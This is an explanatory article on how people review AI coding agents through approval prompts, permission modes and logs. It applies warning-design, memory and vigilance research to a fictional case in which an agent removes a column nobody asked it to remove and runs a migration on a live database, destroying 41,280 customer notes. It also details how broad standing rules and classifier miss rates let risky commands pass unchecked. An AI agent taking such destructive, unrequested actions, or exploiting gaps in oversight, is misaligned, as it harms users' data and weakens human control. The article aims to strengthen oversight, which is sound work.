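# Human attention to safety warnings in long AI agent logs and bulk approvals

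## What agent logs, warnings and approval prompts are

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The software around the agent keeps an agent log, an ordered record of the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and their results. Some papers call this log a trace or trajectory. Before certain actions, the software stops the agent and shows a person an approval prompt, a request to allow or deny that one action. A person can also give a bulk approval, a single decision that authorises many actions, for instance by accepting a plan or saving a standing rule.

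Companies that build and deploy agents treat this person as a safeguard. If the agent is about to delete the wrong data, the person should notice the warning and stop it, or at least find out soon afterwards. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have investigated for decades when people notice or miss warnings. In studies published in 2025 and 2026, researchers examined the same question in people who review AI agents.

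### A task of sixty actions

The example below is fictional. Its prompt is modeled on those in Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists similar accidents from Anthropic's internal incident log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, an agent tried to run migrations (scripts that change the structure of a database) on a service's live database.

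A developer at an online shop asks her agent to add structured delivery fields to each order and to get the tests passing. The agent takes 60 actions: 21 file reads, 20 file edits, 12 runs of the test suite and 7 other commands. It doesn't need her approval to read files. Once it has read enough, it presents a six-step plan, and she accepts it with the option that lets the agent edit files without asking. This is a bulk approval, and it covers all 20 edits before the agent has written any of them.

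When the first test run raises a prompt, the developer picks "Yes, and don't ask again", and the software saves a standing rule for `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any following text. The rule covers the other 11 test runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code writes such a rule to a settings file and applies it in future sessions anywhere in the same repository, whereas permission to edit files ends with the session. Each of the 7 remaining commands gets its own prompt. The developer therefore makes nine decisions about sixty actions.

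Here are five consecutive entries from the log:

| No. | Stated reasoning | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Check the new fields | `npm test` | 212 passed |
| 42 | The old note column is now redundant, so remove it | Edit `0087_delivery.sql` | 1 line added |
| 43 | See which migrations are pending | `npm run migrate:status` | 1 pending. WARNING: connected to shop-production. This migration drops orders.note. 41,280 customer notes will be lost for good. Set DB_ENV=test to use the test copy. |
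| 44 | Apply the pending migration | `npm run migrate` | 1 migration applied |
| 45 | Confirm that nothing broke | `npm test` | 212 passed |

Before action 44, the developer sees this:

```
Bash command
  npm run migrate
  Apply the pending migration

This command requires approval
Do you want to proceed?
  1. Yes
  2. Yes, and don't ask again for: npm run migrate *
  3. No
```

She chooses the first option, and the agent deletes the notes. Anthropic describes both kinds of error the agent made. It removed something nobody had asked it to remove, and it mistook a live resource for a test copy. The warning was accurate and came in time, but it appeared only in the previous action's output, not in the approval prompt.

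### Permission modes

The permission mode determines which actions an agent may run without asking, and therefore how many of the sixty the developer is asked about. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar range for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex has two separate settings, a sandbox mode that limits what the agent can technically access and an approval policy that determines when it must stop and ask.

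| Kind of mode | Claude Code | Codex | Who decides about a risky command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before most changes | Manual | Read-only sandbox, approval on request | A person, each time |
| Edit freely inside the project | `acceptEdits` | Auto preset | A person, for what goes beyond the allowance |
| Automated reviewer | `auto` | Auto-review | A second AI model |
| Fixed allowance, no questions | `dontAsk` | Sandbox with approval policy `never` | Whoever set the limits beforehand |
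| No checks | `bypassPermissions` | Full access | Nobody, apart from a few exceptions |

Claude Code's sixth mode, `plan`, lets the agent explore and write a proposal but normally blocks edits until a person accepts it. The rows are only rough equivalents. Claude Code's `acceptEdits` still prompts for a shell command such as the first test run, while Codex's Auto preset runs commands inside the project folder without a prompt. The migration would raise a prompt in both, in Claude Code because it is a shell command and in Codex because it needs network access, which is off by default. In Claude Code's auto mode, the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions, a model called a classifier would determine whether to run or block the migration.

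Standing rules apply in addition to the mode. Claude Code checks rules that deny first, then rules that force a prompt, then rules that allow, and applies the first match. The rules match a command's text, not what the command does. If the developer had once saved `npm run *` to avoid a harmless prompt, the migration would have run without a prompt too. Claude Code discards known rules this broad when a session enters auto mode, because they would keep the classifier from checking the most damaging commands.

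The permission mode an agent displays doesn't always show who is reviewing its actions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents. Four of the five relied on prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that fell under a permission and offered no way to approve in advance, while its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. A user of that setting could reasonably but wrongly believe she was seeing every request.

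### Deciding beforehand and reading afterwards

A reviewer of agents has to decide whether an action should run, and later read the record to find out what happened. The developer in the example failed at the first job at action 44, but she or a colleague can still do the second after action 60. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh call these jobs real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. They add steering, which means setting limits and giving instructions before the agent starts, and includes standing rules and permission modes.

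A mistake has different consequences in each job. Wrongly allowing the migration destroys the data, while wrongly denying it causes a delay of a minute or two as the agent looks for another way. By the time someone reads the log, the data is already gone, but a reader who overlooks entry 43 misses the chance to restore a backup before customers complain, or to correct the rule or setting that let the agent reach the live database.

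Approval prompts and logs also differ in how much they show the reviewer. A prompt shows one command and a short description, and the agent waits for the answer. A log contains everything, so it can take a long time to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw record ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

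Some failures show up only in the log. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It measured only one fly and used the result for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the result fell within the accepted range. The scientists found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps, none of which was an obvious one to deny.

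People often come to a log because something else has raised suspicion. OpenAI describes such a routine for its own use of Codex. When an alert from a company computer reports unusual behaviour, an AI triage agent reviews the original request, the tool activity, the approval decisions and the results, then passes its analysis to the security team. A human reader there starts with a reason to look, unlike the shop's developer, who has 212 passing tests on her screen.

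### From seeing a warning to acting on it

Between a warning on the screen and a changed decision lie several steps, and human-factors researchers have a standard model of them, the Communication–Human Information Processing model or C-HIP. Conzola and Wogalter (2001), in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, describe it as a sequence in which any stage can become a bottleneck that halts the rest. Communications of the ACM carried an account of Serge Egelman's doctoral research, which applied the model to computer security warnings. For entry 43 the steps are these:

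1. The developer sees the warning. Her attention has to switch to one table cell among sixty rows.
2. She reads it. Attention must stay there long enough to take in the content. If she registers the word WARNING and scrolls on, she knows nothing about the notes.
3. She understands it. She needs to know that "shop-production" is the live database and that dropping a column deletes what the column holds.
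4. She believes it. If this tool prints a warning on every run, she may take this one for more of the same.
5. She acts on it. She has to care enough to interrupt work that seems to be going well, and she needs a means of doing so. In Claude Code she could choose "No" and attach a comment with the reason, which goes to the agent, and the agent carries on with that in mind.

A warning that nearly everyone sees can still fail often, because it can fail at any of the five steps. As a made-up example, if each step succeeded nine times in ten, the warning would change behaviour in 59% of cases (0.9⁵).

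*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) reviews experiments on what helps at each step. According to the review, an effective warning has a signal word, a description of the hazard, the consequences, and an instruction for avoiding them. Entry 43 has all four, but its appearance and placement are poor. Colour, borders, large type and high contrast make people more likely to notice a warning, while clutter around it makes them slower to notice it. Warnings also work best close to the hazard in both time and space. In one experiment cited in the review, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the file cabinet they were working with. The counterpart for an agent would be a warning inside the approval prompt for action 44. Most of this evidence comes from labels, signs and product instructions, so it is better evidence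 that these features help in software than of how much they help.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The steps describe how a single warning fails. To compare reviewers, or the same reviewer early and late in a session, researchers need a measure that covers many decisions. They usually take it from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to analyse tasks such as watching a radar screen.

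A reviewer's decision has four possible outcomes. Stopping a dangerous action is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Stopping a safe action is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of safe actions that she stops.

The theory assumes that every action gives the reviewer some impression of danger, and that these impressions vary. Safe actions produce a bell curve of impressions, and dangerous actions produce a second curve of the same width, further up the scale. She stops whatever exceeds a threshold. Two numbers then describe her:

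d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves and measures how well the reviewer can tell dangerous actions from safe ones. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A higher c means she requires more evidence before she calls an action dangerous.

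A reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 stops 84% of dangerous actions and 16% of safe ones. If she becomes more reluctant to object, and c rises to 1 while d′ stays at 2, she stops 50% of dangerous actions and about 2% of safe ones. She now lets through 50 of every 100 dangerous actions instead of 16, although her ability to tell dangerous actions from safe ones has not changed.

A colleague's hit rate might also fall from 84% to 50% while she continues to stop 16% of safe actions. Her d′ would then have dropped from 2 to 1, meaning that she has become worse at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, perhaps because she is tired or the log has become harder to read. Both reviewers miss half the dangerous actions, but a reminder of the harm a miss can do might help the first, whereas the second needs a break or better information. Readers can't distinguish these two cases if a study reports only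 misses. Approval rates are even less informative. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of prompts, which would fit a careful reviewer of mostly safe commands as well as a careless one.

In Anthropic's own tests of its action classifier, adding a second stage changed both d′ and c. The fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. When a slower second stage re-examined the actions the first had flagged, misses rose to 17% and false alarms fell to 0.4%. By the formulas, d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6 and c from about −0.1 to 0.8. By this estimate, the full system discriminates better than its first stage but misses more dangerous actions because it requires stronger evidence to block. The estimate is rough, since the misses come from only 52 recorded actions and the false alarms from a separate set of 10,000.

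The developer's session contained only one dangerous action, so her hit rate can only be 0% or 100%, and z in the formulas is infinite at both. To avoid this, researchers have to plant several dangerous items in each session or pool results from many reviewers. Approval prompts require separate decisions, which an experimenter can count. A person reading a log afterwards doesn't make a separate decision about each of its sixty entries, so the experimenter has to ask for a verdict, for example on every action or on the log as a whole.

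## How a warning's position in a sequence affects whether people notice and use it

In the shop example, the warning appeared one action before the agent deleted the customer notes. The software could have put it elsewhere, such as at the top of the log, in the agent's closing message or above the "Yes" in the approval prompt. The best place depends on how a person needs to use the warning. Someone explaining the accident to customers the next day needs to remember it. A colleague reading the log to decide whether the session was safe has to weigh it against dozens of entries that look fine. The developer at action 44 has to change what she was about to do. Psychologists have studied memory, judgement and action in separate experiments, and a position that helps with one can be poor for another.

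### Which items people remember

Much of the research on order and memory uses free recall, in which people hear or see a list of words and then write down as many as they can in any order. In 1962, Bennet Murdock tested 103 people this way. Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)* notes that all of them were students on an introductory psychology course. His lists ran from 10 to 40 words, at one or two seconds a word. The students remembered the last several words best, the first few fairly well, and the words in between poorly and at a roughly even rate. Psychologists call the advantage of early items primacy and the advantage of late items recency. Longer lists mainly had a longer poorly remembered middle, which made up a larger share of the list.

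Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz showed in 1966 that the same change can affect the two ends of this curve differently. Save My Exams' *Key Study* describes one of their experiments, in which 46 men enlisted in the US army each saw 15 lists of 15 words. They recalled some lists at once and others after counting aloud for 10 or 30 seconds, which kept them from silently repeating the words. With immediate recall, the curve had its usual shape. Ten seconds of counting removed most of the recency effect and thirty seconds removed all of it, while the first words kept their advantage. In another experiment, with 20-word lists, allowing more time per word improved recall of the beginning and middle of the list but not of the end.

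They proposed that people hold the last few words in a short-term store, which counting soon overwrites, whereas the first words have been repeated more and have reached long-term memory. *The Primacy Effect in Short Term Memory* reports two further experiments whose results fit this explanation. List length and the meaningfulness of the words affected recall of the early part of the list, while delay affected only recall of the end.

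On this account, the short-term store holds four or five words and each new word pushes out an old one, so the last words on a list get the least repetition. Fergus Craik predicted in *The fate of primary memory items in free recall* that people would recall those words worst in a later test, even though they were the easiest to recall at first. His results confirmed this.

In a working session, minutes of other activity separate one warning from the next, unlike the items in a typical word list. Robert Bjork and William Whitten found recency, meaning better recall of the last items, even when people did an unrelated task between items and after the last one. If recency came only from a short-term store, the task should have erased it. Bjork (2001) recalls that the result led the two of them and other researchers to question the short-term-store explanation. A common alternative is that recency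 depends on the gap between items relative to the time since the last one. By that rule, the last of several warnings five minutes apart should stand out five minutes after the session, but hardly at all the next morning.

Primacy seems to depend on effort. Glenberg's *A two-process account of long-term serial position effects* reports four experiments in which 60 undergraduates recalled word pairs separated by other activity. The advantage of the first pairs shrank when a harder task between pairs made repetition difficult, or when the students weren't told to learn the pairs. Neither change affected recency. In *Primacy and Recency in the Continuous Distractor Paradigm*, Poltrock and MacLeod (1977) put 15 seconds of distraction before and after every word in ten-word lists. They found primacy only in immediate recall and in later tests that followed it.

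A developer thinking about delivery fields isn't rehearsing the agent's early output or expecting a memory test. This makes her similar to the participants who showed the weakest primacy effect, so she may not remember a warning just because it came first.

A warning's position should matter less to someone who can search a saved log. Bjork and Whitten found no long-term recency in recognition tests, in which people see an item and decide whether it was on the list, and searching a log for the word "production" is closer to recognising than to recalling. Cues also help people who have no log open. Smith (2010), in *On-product Warnings as Reminders*, cites a 1966 experiment by Tulving and Pearlstone in which a hint could bring back information that people had failed to recall unaided. For a developer who has forgotten the start of a session, seeing the words "live database" at the right moment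 may be enough of a reminder.

### Which items count most in a judgement

A person can remember every entry in a log and still give one of them too much or too little weight. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the best-known theory of how order affects such judgements, the belief-adjustment model, in *Cognitive Psychology*, in 1992. In this model, people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new piece of evidence:

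Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Sₖ is the strength of a belief after item k, from 0 to 1, and Sₖ₋₁ is its strength before that item. The person's rating of the item is s(xₖ), and wₖ is how much weight she gives it. She rates the item against a reference point, R. When people judge whether each item supports or contradicts a claim, as they do when answering "Was this session safe?", R is 0 and the ratings run from −1 to +1. When they estimate a quantity, such as an average, R is their current belief, and each item moves that belief towards its own value.

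The weight wₖ depends on the current belief, Sₖ₋₁. For an item that contradicts the claim, wₖ = αSₖ₋₁, and for one that supports it, wₖ = β(1 − Sₖ₋₁), where α and β describe how sensitive the person is to contradicting and supporting evidence. The same contrary evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, who tested this model with experts, also describe this property in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*.

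Suppose that a colleague reads the developer's log and starts with a belief of 0.5 that the session was safe. She rates a passing test run at +0.6 and the warning at −0.6, and both α and β are 1. These numbers are invented, but they show how the equation works:

- If she reads the warning first, her belief falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20. The test run then raises it to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68.
- If she reads the test run first, her belief rises to 0.80. The warning then lowers it to 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32.

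Depending on their order, the same two items leave her thinking the session was probably safe or probably unsafe. In the actual log, the warning comes between two test runs. Her belief that the session was safe rises from 0.50 to 0.80 after the first run, falls to 0.32 after the warning, and rises to 0.73 when the tests pass again at entry 45, even though the notes are still gone and the tests never checked for them. The equation puts every item on a single scale, so an irrelevant success can cancel a serious warning. A hurried reader may make the same mistake.

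In the model, order makes no difference when all the evidence points the same way, as in a log that contains only good news. A supporting item rated +0.6 removes 60% of the remaining doubt and one rated +0.2 removes 20%, so a reader's doubt falls from 0.5 to 0.16 in either order (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8).

Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions for mixed evidence also depend on when people give their judgement and how much they have to take in:

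| Evidence | Judging after every item | Judging once, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | A pull towards primacy | A pull towards primacy |

People who judge a few simple items only after seeing them all can start from the first and make a single adjustment for the rest, which gives the first item an advantage. Complex items are too much to hold in mind at once, so people update their judgment after each one, even when nobody asks them to, and the latest item counts most. Hogarth and Einhorn treated up to about a dozen items as a short series and 17 or more as a long one. They expected people to respond less to new evidence as it accumulates in a long series.

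Because a sixty-entry log is a long series of complex items, the model predicts two opposing effects. The reader updates her belief after each entry, which favours late items, but she also responds less to each new one. If α had dropped to 0.3 by entry 43, the warning would lower her belief from 0.80 to only 0.66. The model doesn't predict which effect will be stronger in a particular log. Its prediction is clearer for the developer's prompts. She makes only nine decisions, each as it comes up, so her latest impression should count most.

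#### Tests of the model

Auditors were an obvious group to test because they collect evidence in sequence and revise their opinion of a company's accounts as they go. *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviews a large body of this work and describes the model as integral to accounting research on belief revision. In *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) summarise the model's main prediction as strong recency for conflicting information and no order effect for consistent information. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) reported recency effects among auditors.

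*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model both by comparing groups and by giving the same people different orders. It found significant recency when the evidence conflicted, and more when the conflicting items were further apart in value. Recency persisted after training meant to help people understand the task. Telling agent reviewers about order effects may therefore do little to protect them, although their training might differ from the study's.

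Averages can also make the effect of order look more universal than it is. Sarnoff found that people's beliefs were, on average, close to the answers that probability theory prescribes. Order had a large effect on only a quarter to a third of participants, who overreacted to the latest signal when it conflicted with what they already believed. A more widespread effect was that people who received evidence piece by piece ended up with more extreme beliefs than people who received a summary of the same information. Two colleagues could therefore disagree about the developer's session because one read the entries and the other read an accurate summary.

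In these experiments, the researcher decides what counts as evidence and when each person sees it, whereas a log reader chooses what to read and in what order. She may jump to the last entry, search for errors or give up at entry 30. In code review, the order in which a tool lists files also affects which ones get attention. The belief-adjustment model is useful for predicting how a log reader weighs the entries she has read and understood, but not whether she will reach entry 43.

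### Which warnings change the next action

Research on warning labels is closest to the developer's problem because it observes what people do. In 1987 Michael Wogalter and five co-workers asked people to mix chemicals from written instructions and observed whether they put on protective equipment. More people did so when the warning came before the instructions than when it came after. People who carried out the steps as they read them had finished the hazardous work before they reached a warning at the end.

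*Product warning labels*, a University of Michigan news report by Pobojewski, describes experiments in which Paul Frantz compared a separate warning section with warnings placed inside the directions. Frantz told 80 undergraduates that he was studying how background music affects household tasks. A hidden camera recorded them as they unclogged a sink with a mock drain cleaner and applied a mock wood sealant to a plant stand. Each product had four versions of its label. One was modelled on a commercial label, and the other three varied the location of the safety information, how explicit it was, and whether the text was a paragraph or a numbered list.

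When Frantz moved safety information into the directions, the share of students who read it rose from 48% to 82%. More than twice as many students followed a precaution when its wording was explicit, for example when the label told them to open a window and didn't just call for good ventilation. Together, the two changes raised compliance to six times that of the original label. The numbered list made no significant difference. Frantz concluded that people scan a label for whatever helps them finish the job and filter out the rest, including a prominent coloured box of warnings.

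Wogalter and colleagues call the evidence on placement within instructions equivocal, because some studies favour a warning before the instructions and others favour one among them. But the chemistry experiment compared a warning before the instructions with one after them, while Frantz compared a warning in a separate section with one in the directions themselves. A warning in the directions, just before the hazardous step, would be consistent with both results.

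*The influence of position, highlighting, and imbedding on warning effectiveness*, a master's thesis, also observed people using a product. It compared warning sections at the top, middle and bottom of the label, with and without highlighting, and found that neither position nor highlighting significantly affected compliance. But when a superfluous statement came first within the warning, people stopped reading before they reached the critical information, and fewer complied. Even in the best condition, only 37% complied.

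That experiment also had a group whose label put the critical information in the directions, with no warning section. Many more people in this group read the warning and could recall it fully afterwards, but forgot to follow it when they used the product. People who read a precaution in a separate section may therefore be less likely to forget to follow it, but Frantz's results suggest that fewer people will read it there. Together, these findings support placing a warning among the steps while making it look different from them.

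#### Warnings that get in the way

In 1993, Paul Frantz and Timothy Rhoades placed warnings where they would interrupt the task. Smith reports that more people complied with these than with warnings that were only attached to an object. Frantz and Rhoades start with a task analysis, which lists the steps of a job in order, and then look for the point where a person must come across the warning. Wogalter and colleagues cite similar experiments in which people had to physically handle the warning to use the product. These people noticed the warning more, remembered it better and complied more often.

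Interruption is especially useful for people who think they already know what they're doing. Smith describes a study in which 35 people rated 12 products, and the more familiar they were with a product, the less likely they were to read its warning (a correlation of −0.66). He also cites a survey of 365 vehicle owners, 59% of whom said they had read the owner's manual. These readers estimated that they had covered about 53% of the text. In a 1995 experiment he cites, a warning on the product led to more compliance than one on the box or in the manual, and only the warning on the product reached the more expert users.

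Smith's own experiment tested whether an early warning and a late one work better together than either does alone. His participants had to install computer memory, which static electricity can damage. Some had longer to read the manual, which contained a warning, and some found a warning label on the product. Both the label and the longer reading time increased compliance, and their effects added up. An explicit label also worked better than a general one, however long people had spent with the manual. The label therefore served as a reminder for those who already knew about the hazard and as a first warning for those who didn't.

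#### The rule for written procedures

People who write procedures for laboratories, power plants and similar workplaces have a firm rule that a caution goes directly before the step it applies to. The US Department of Energy's guide for writers of technical procedures includes this rule. Workers often carry out each step as soon as they have read it, so a caution that follows the step comes too late. If the caution is three pages earlier, a worker may have forgotten it, or may have taken over from a colleague halfway through and never read it.

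Procedure writers also tend to keep instructions out of the caution and make them separate steps. A worker who ticks off numbered steps can easily pass over an action hidden in a paragraph of warning text. The warning in entry 43 has this fault, because the command to use the test copy is its last sentence. Someone who wrote the migration as a procedure would put it like this:

```
1. Set DB_ENV=test.

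CAUTION: On shop-production, the next step permanently
deletes 41,280 customer notes.

2. Run npm run migrate.
```

In practice, this is compatible with the advice that a good warning includes directions for avoiding the hazard, though the two seem to conflict. Unlike a label on a bottle, which has to contain everything in one place, a procedure can make the safe choice a separate step.

### Four places for a warning about an agent

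The experiments used word lists, audit evidence and household products, so applying their results to agents requires inference. Most of the label studies also observed people who encountered a warning once, so they are a poor match for people who answer prompts every day. The inferences are strongest when the agent's user is in a similar situation to the people in the experiment.

#### The top of the log

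A warning at the top of the log suits a colleague who reads the record afterwards. She sees it before any reassuring entries, even if she stops reading after a minute. The finding that people quit reading a warning when it begins with something superfluous suggests that the first line should be "deleted 41,280 customer notes from the live database at action 44", not a heading such as "Session report" or a list of the files the agent read. The software can write this line only after the deletion, so it would have to add it to the top of a finished log.

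An early warning is much weaker for the developer. If the first entry had included a warning that the agent was connected to the live database, 43 actions would have come between it and her decision. In the chemistry experiment, a warning before the instructions worked better than one after them, but that result comes from a single short task, so it offers little support for a warning at the start of a long session in which she's busy with other things. An accepted plan has the same weakness, since she approves it before the agent has found out which migrations are pending.

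#### The risky step

The warning in entry 43 is close to the hazard, as the procedure rule requires, and comes before the action. This position suits someone who reads the log line by line, because she can see what information the agent had when it went ahead. Its drawbacks are that the entry is deep in a long series, where the belief-adjustment model predicts that readers will respond less to new evidence, and that a passing test follows two rows later.

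Wording can compensate for some of this. The result in entry 43 opens with "1 pending", and the loss of the notes appears only in the third sentence after that. The experiments on embedded and explicit warnings both support putting the loss first. A tool could print "WARNING: this migration will permanently delete 41,280 customer notes from the live database" before the count of pending migrations. Better wording wouldn't have helped the developer if she never looked at the output, and the software didn't require her to.

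#### The closing summary

A closing summary comes too late to prevent the deletion, but it can still affect how people judge the session. The developer reads it last, so it carries more weight if she judges the session immediately. A cheerful final message could outweigh an earlier warning for the minority who noticed that warning but overreact to the latest conflicting signal.

Agents often finish by reporting that the work is complete and the tests pass. In the shop example, a summary like that would be true but harmful, because the good news would come last. A safer summary would end with the deletion and the steps for restoring a backup. The developer should also act on the warning, or at least write it down, before starting something else. In Glanzer and Cunitz's experiment, thirty seconds of counting removed the recency effect for words. A vivid warning is more memorable than a word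 on a list, but an afternoon of other work is also a much longer distraction than thirty seconds of counting.

Sarnoff found that people formed less extreme beliefs from a summary than from piecemeal evidence, which is another reason to include a summary. This advantage depends on the summary containing the same information as the sequence. An agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy may leave out the one fact that matters, making its summary wrong even if it is moderate.

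#### The approval button

The approval prompt has the best support from the label experiments, because it interrupts the person just as she is about to act. The developer's prompt contained no warning. A prompt that follows the research on placement might look like this:

```
CAUTION: permanently deletes 41,280 customer notes
Database: shop-production (live)

Bash command
  npm run migrate

Do you want to proceed?
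  1. No, switch to the test copy (DB_ENV=test)
  2. Yes, delete the notes
```

The loss comes first, and the caution comes before the command. She can choose the safe alternative with one key instead of finding it in a paragraph and typing it. Smith's experiment suggests also keeping the warning in entry 43, because an earlier warning and a reminder at the point of action each helped.

This prompt is harder to build than to design because the software has to detect when text in one action's output concerns the next command. The agent in the example had just missed that connection, so it can't be relied on to do this. A migration tool could supply the caution in a format the approval software can read, or a second AI model could look for warnings in the recent output. Either could miss a hazard, and reviewers might then think a prompt without a caution is safer than they would have if prompts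 never included cautions.

With a standing rule that covers the migration, no prompt appears, so the only warning is the one in the log.

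## How detection falls as a review session goes on

When a warning appears only in the log, a reviewer has to be paying attention when she reaches it. She may reach it within minutes of opening the log, but that log could be her seventh of the afternoon. People monitoring for infrequent signals tend to miss more of them as time goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Psychologists have studied it since the Second World War, mostly with people who watched simple displays at a pace set by the experimenter. Log reviewers read meaningful text at their own pace, so it's less clear how much the decrement affects them.

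### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British radar operators on air patrols missed German submarines on their screens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he reproduced the operators' working conditions in a laboratory. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one 0.3-inch step a second. They had to press a button when they saw it take a double step, which happened rarely and unpredictably.

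Correct detections of the double steps fell by 10% in the first half hour, even though the steps were clear enough to see (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023, *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*). Performance then declined more slowly for the rest of the watch. Most later experiments found a similar curve, with a steep early fall followed by a plateau or a gentler slope. The fall usually begins within 15 minutes, but can begin within eight in very demanding tasks.

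Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that Mackworth could also reduce or remove the decrement with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so companies that rely on telling reviewers to stay alert may see little benefit.

People also respond more slowly as a watch goes on. This matters much less at an approval prompt, where the agent waits for a response, than on a radar screen, where a signal may disappear before the operator reacts.

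### Why people report fewer signals

Hits can fall over a session because sensitivity drops or because people adopt a stricter criterion, which also reduces false alarms. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect of time to a stricter criterion, although hits didn't actually fall in their experiment. But the same year, J. Mackworth and Taylor had people watch for brief pauses in a moving clock hand and found that sensitivity fell, even in a forced-choice version of the task, where the criterion is irrelevant. In 1977, Swets reviewed about 30 further applications of signal detection theory and concluded that people consistently become stricter over time, which often explains the whole fall in hits. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

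In a 1995 meta-analysis, See and colleagues argued that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, declines in many more kinds of task than earlier reviewers had thought. They pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, and sensitivity declined in the great majority. The average effect was 0.71, calculated by dividing the fall between the first and last periods by the unexplained variation in the scores.

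#### Too few false alarms to count

In 2016 Thomson and colleagues challenged this conclusion. Many vigilance tasks are so easy or so short that people make almost no false alarms. When people raise their criterion, meaning they need stronger evidence before they report a signal, their hits drop but their false-alarm rate has almost no room to fall, so the change looks like a loss of sensitivity.

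For example, suppose an observer's d′ is 4 throughout a session, but her criterion rises from 0.5 in the first half to 1.5 in the second. Her hit rate falls from 93% to 69%, and her false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. With only 100 safe items in each half, the experimenter may well count no false alarms in either. To keep z finite, he enters half a false alarm, a rate of 0.5%, for each half. The formula then gives a d′ of 4.1 for the first half and 3.1 for the second, an apparent drop of a quarter, although her true d′ has not changed.

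Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking participants to watch a series of words for the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For the second group, the researchers replaced some of the objects with lures, which were the names of creatures without four legs. Lures were as common as targets and tempting enough to produce false alarms. When the researchers analysed all the words together, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity. But comparing only targets with lures showed that participants became stricter over time about what they counted as a target, while staying equally good at telling the two apart.

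Logs also contain lures, such as a migration that really runs on the test database. If log readers behave like the people in this experiment, a tired reader could still tell the two migrations apart when asked directly, but would be less inclined to object unprompted. However, the result comes from one task with single words, and Fraulini and colleagues have disputed its theory and methods. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues left out large parts of the earlier research.

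#### Looking away

A person whose attention lapses reports nothing during the lapse, whether the items are dangerous or safe. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani used a method that can separate lapses from the other two causes. They varied the strength of the signals and plotted how often people reported signals of each strength, early and late in the session. A loss of sensitivity makes this curve less steep, and a stricter criterion shifts it towards stronger signals. Lapses lower its top, because people sometimes miss even the strongest signals. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three causes.

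Later work supports only part of that finding. An earlier analysis of a large set of laboratory and online data had found a highly significant loss of sensitivity, but when other researchers applied the curve method to the same data, they found evidence of lapses instead. Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that studies using this method since 2021 have confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses as robust contributors to the decline. Klein and Feltmate accept that lapses and rare false alarms can make sensitivity appear to fall, but they consider it unwarranted to rule out a real loss in every task.

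Lapses can distort d′ and c. The reviewer in the earlier example, with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, stops 84% of dangerous actions and 16% of safe ones. If she now approves 40% of the actions without looking, she stops 50% and about 10%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.3 and a c of 0.65. She appears less able to tell dangerous actions from safe ones and more reluctant to stop any, even though she judges the actions she looks at as she did before.

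This difference affects which problems a reviewer misses in a log. A reviewer with a stricter criterion for objecting mostly lets through doubtful cases and would probably still object to the loss of 41,280 customer notes, but one whose attention has lapsed can miss that loss as easily as anything else.

### Overload, underload and effort

According to overload theories, monitoring is hard work that drains a limited supply of mental resources faster than the person can restore it. People do describe vigilance tasks as effortful, tiring and stressful. In studies of blood flow in the brain, both the speed of the flow and detection fell during the task.

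According to underload theories, the work is so monotonous that attention drifts away from the task, either into a mindless routine or towards the person's own thoughts. When experimenters ask people what they are thinking about, people report more off-task thoughts as the session goes on. Under a simple overload theory, these thoughts should become less common, because someone who is running out of mental resources has less to spare for daydreaming.

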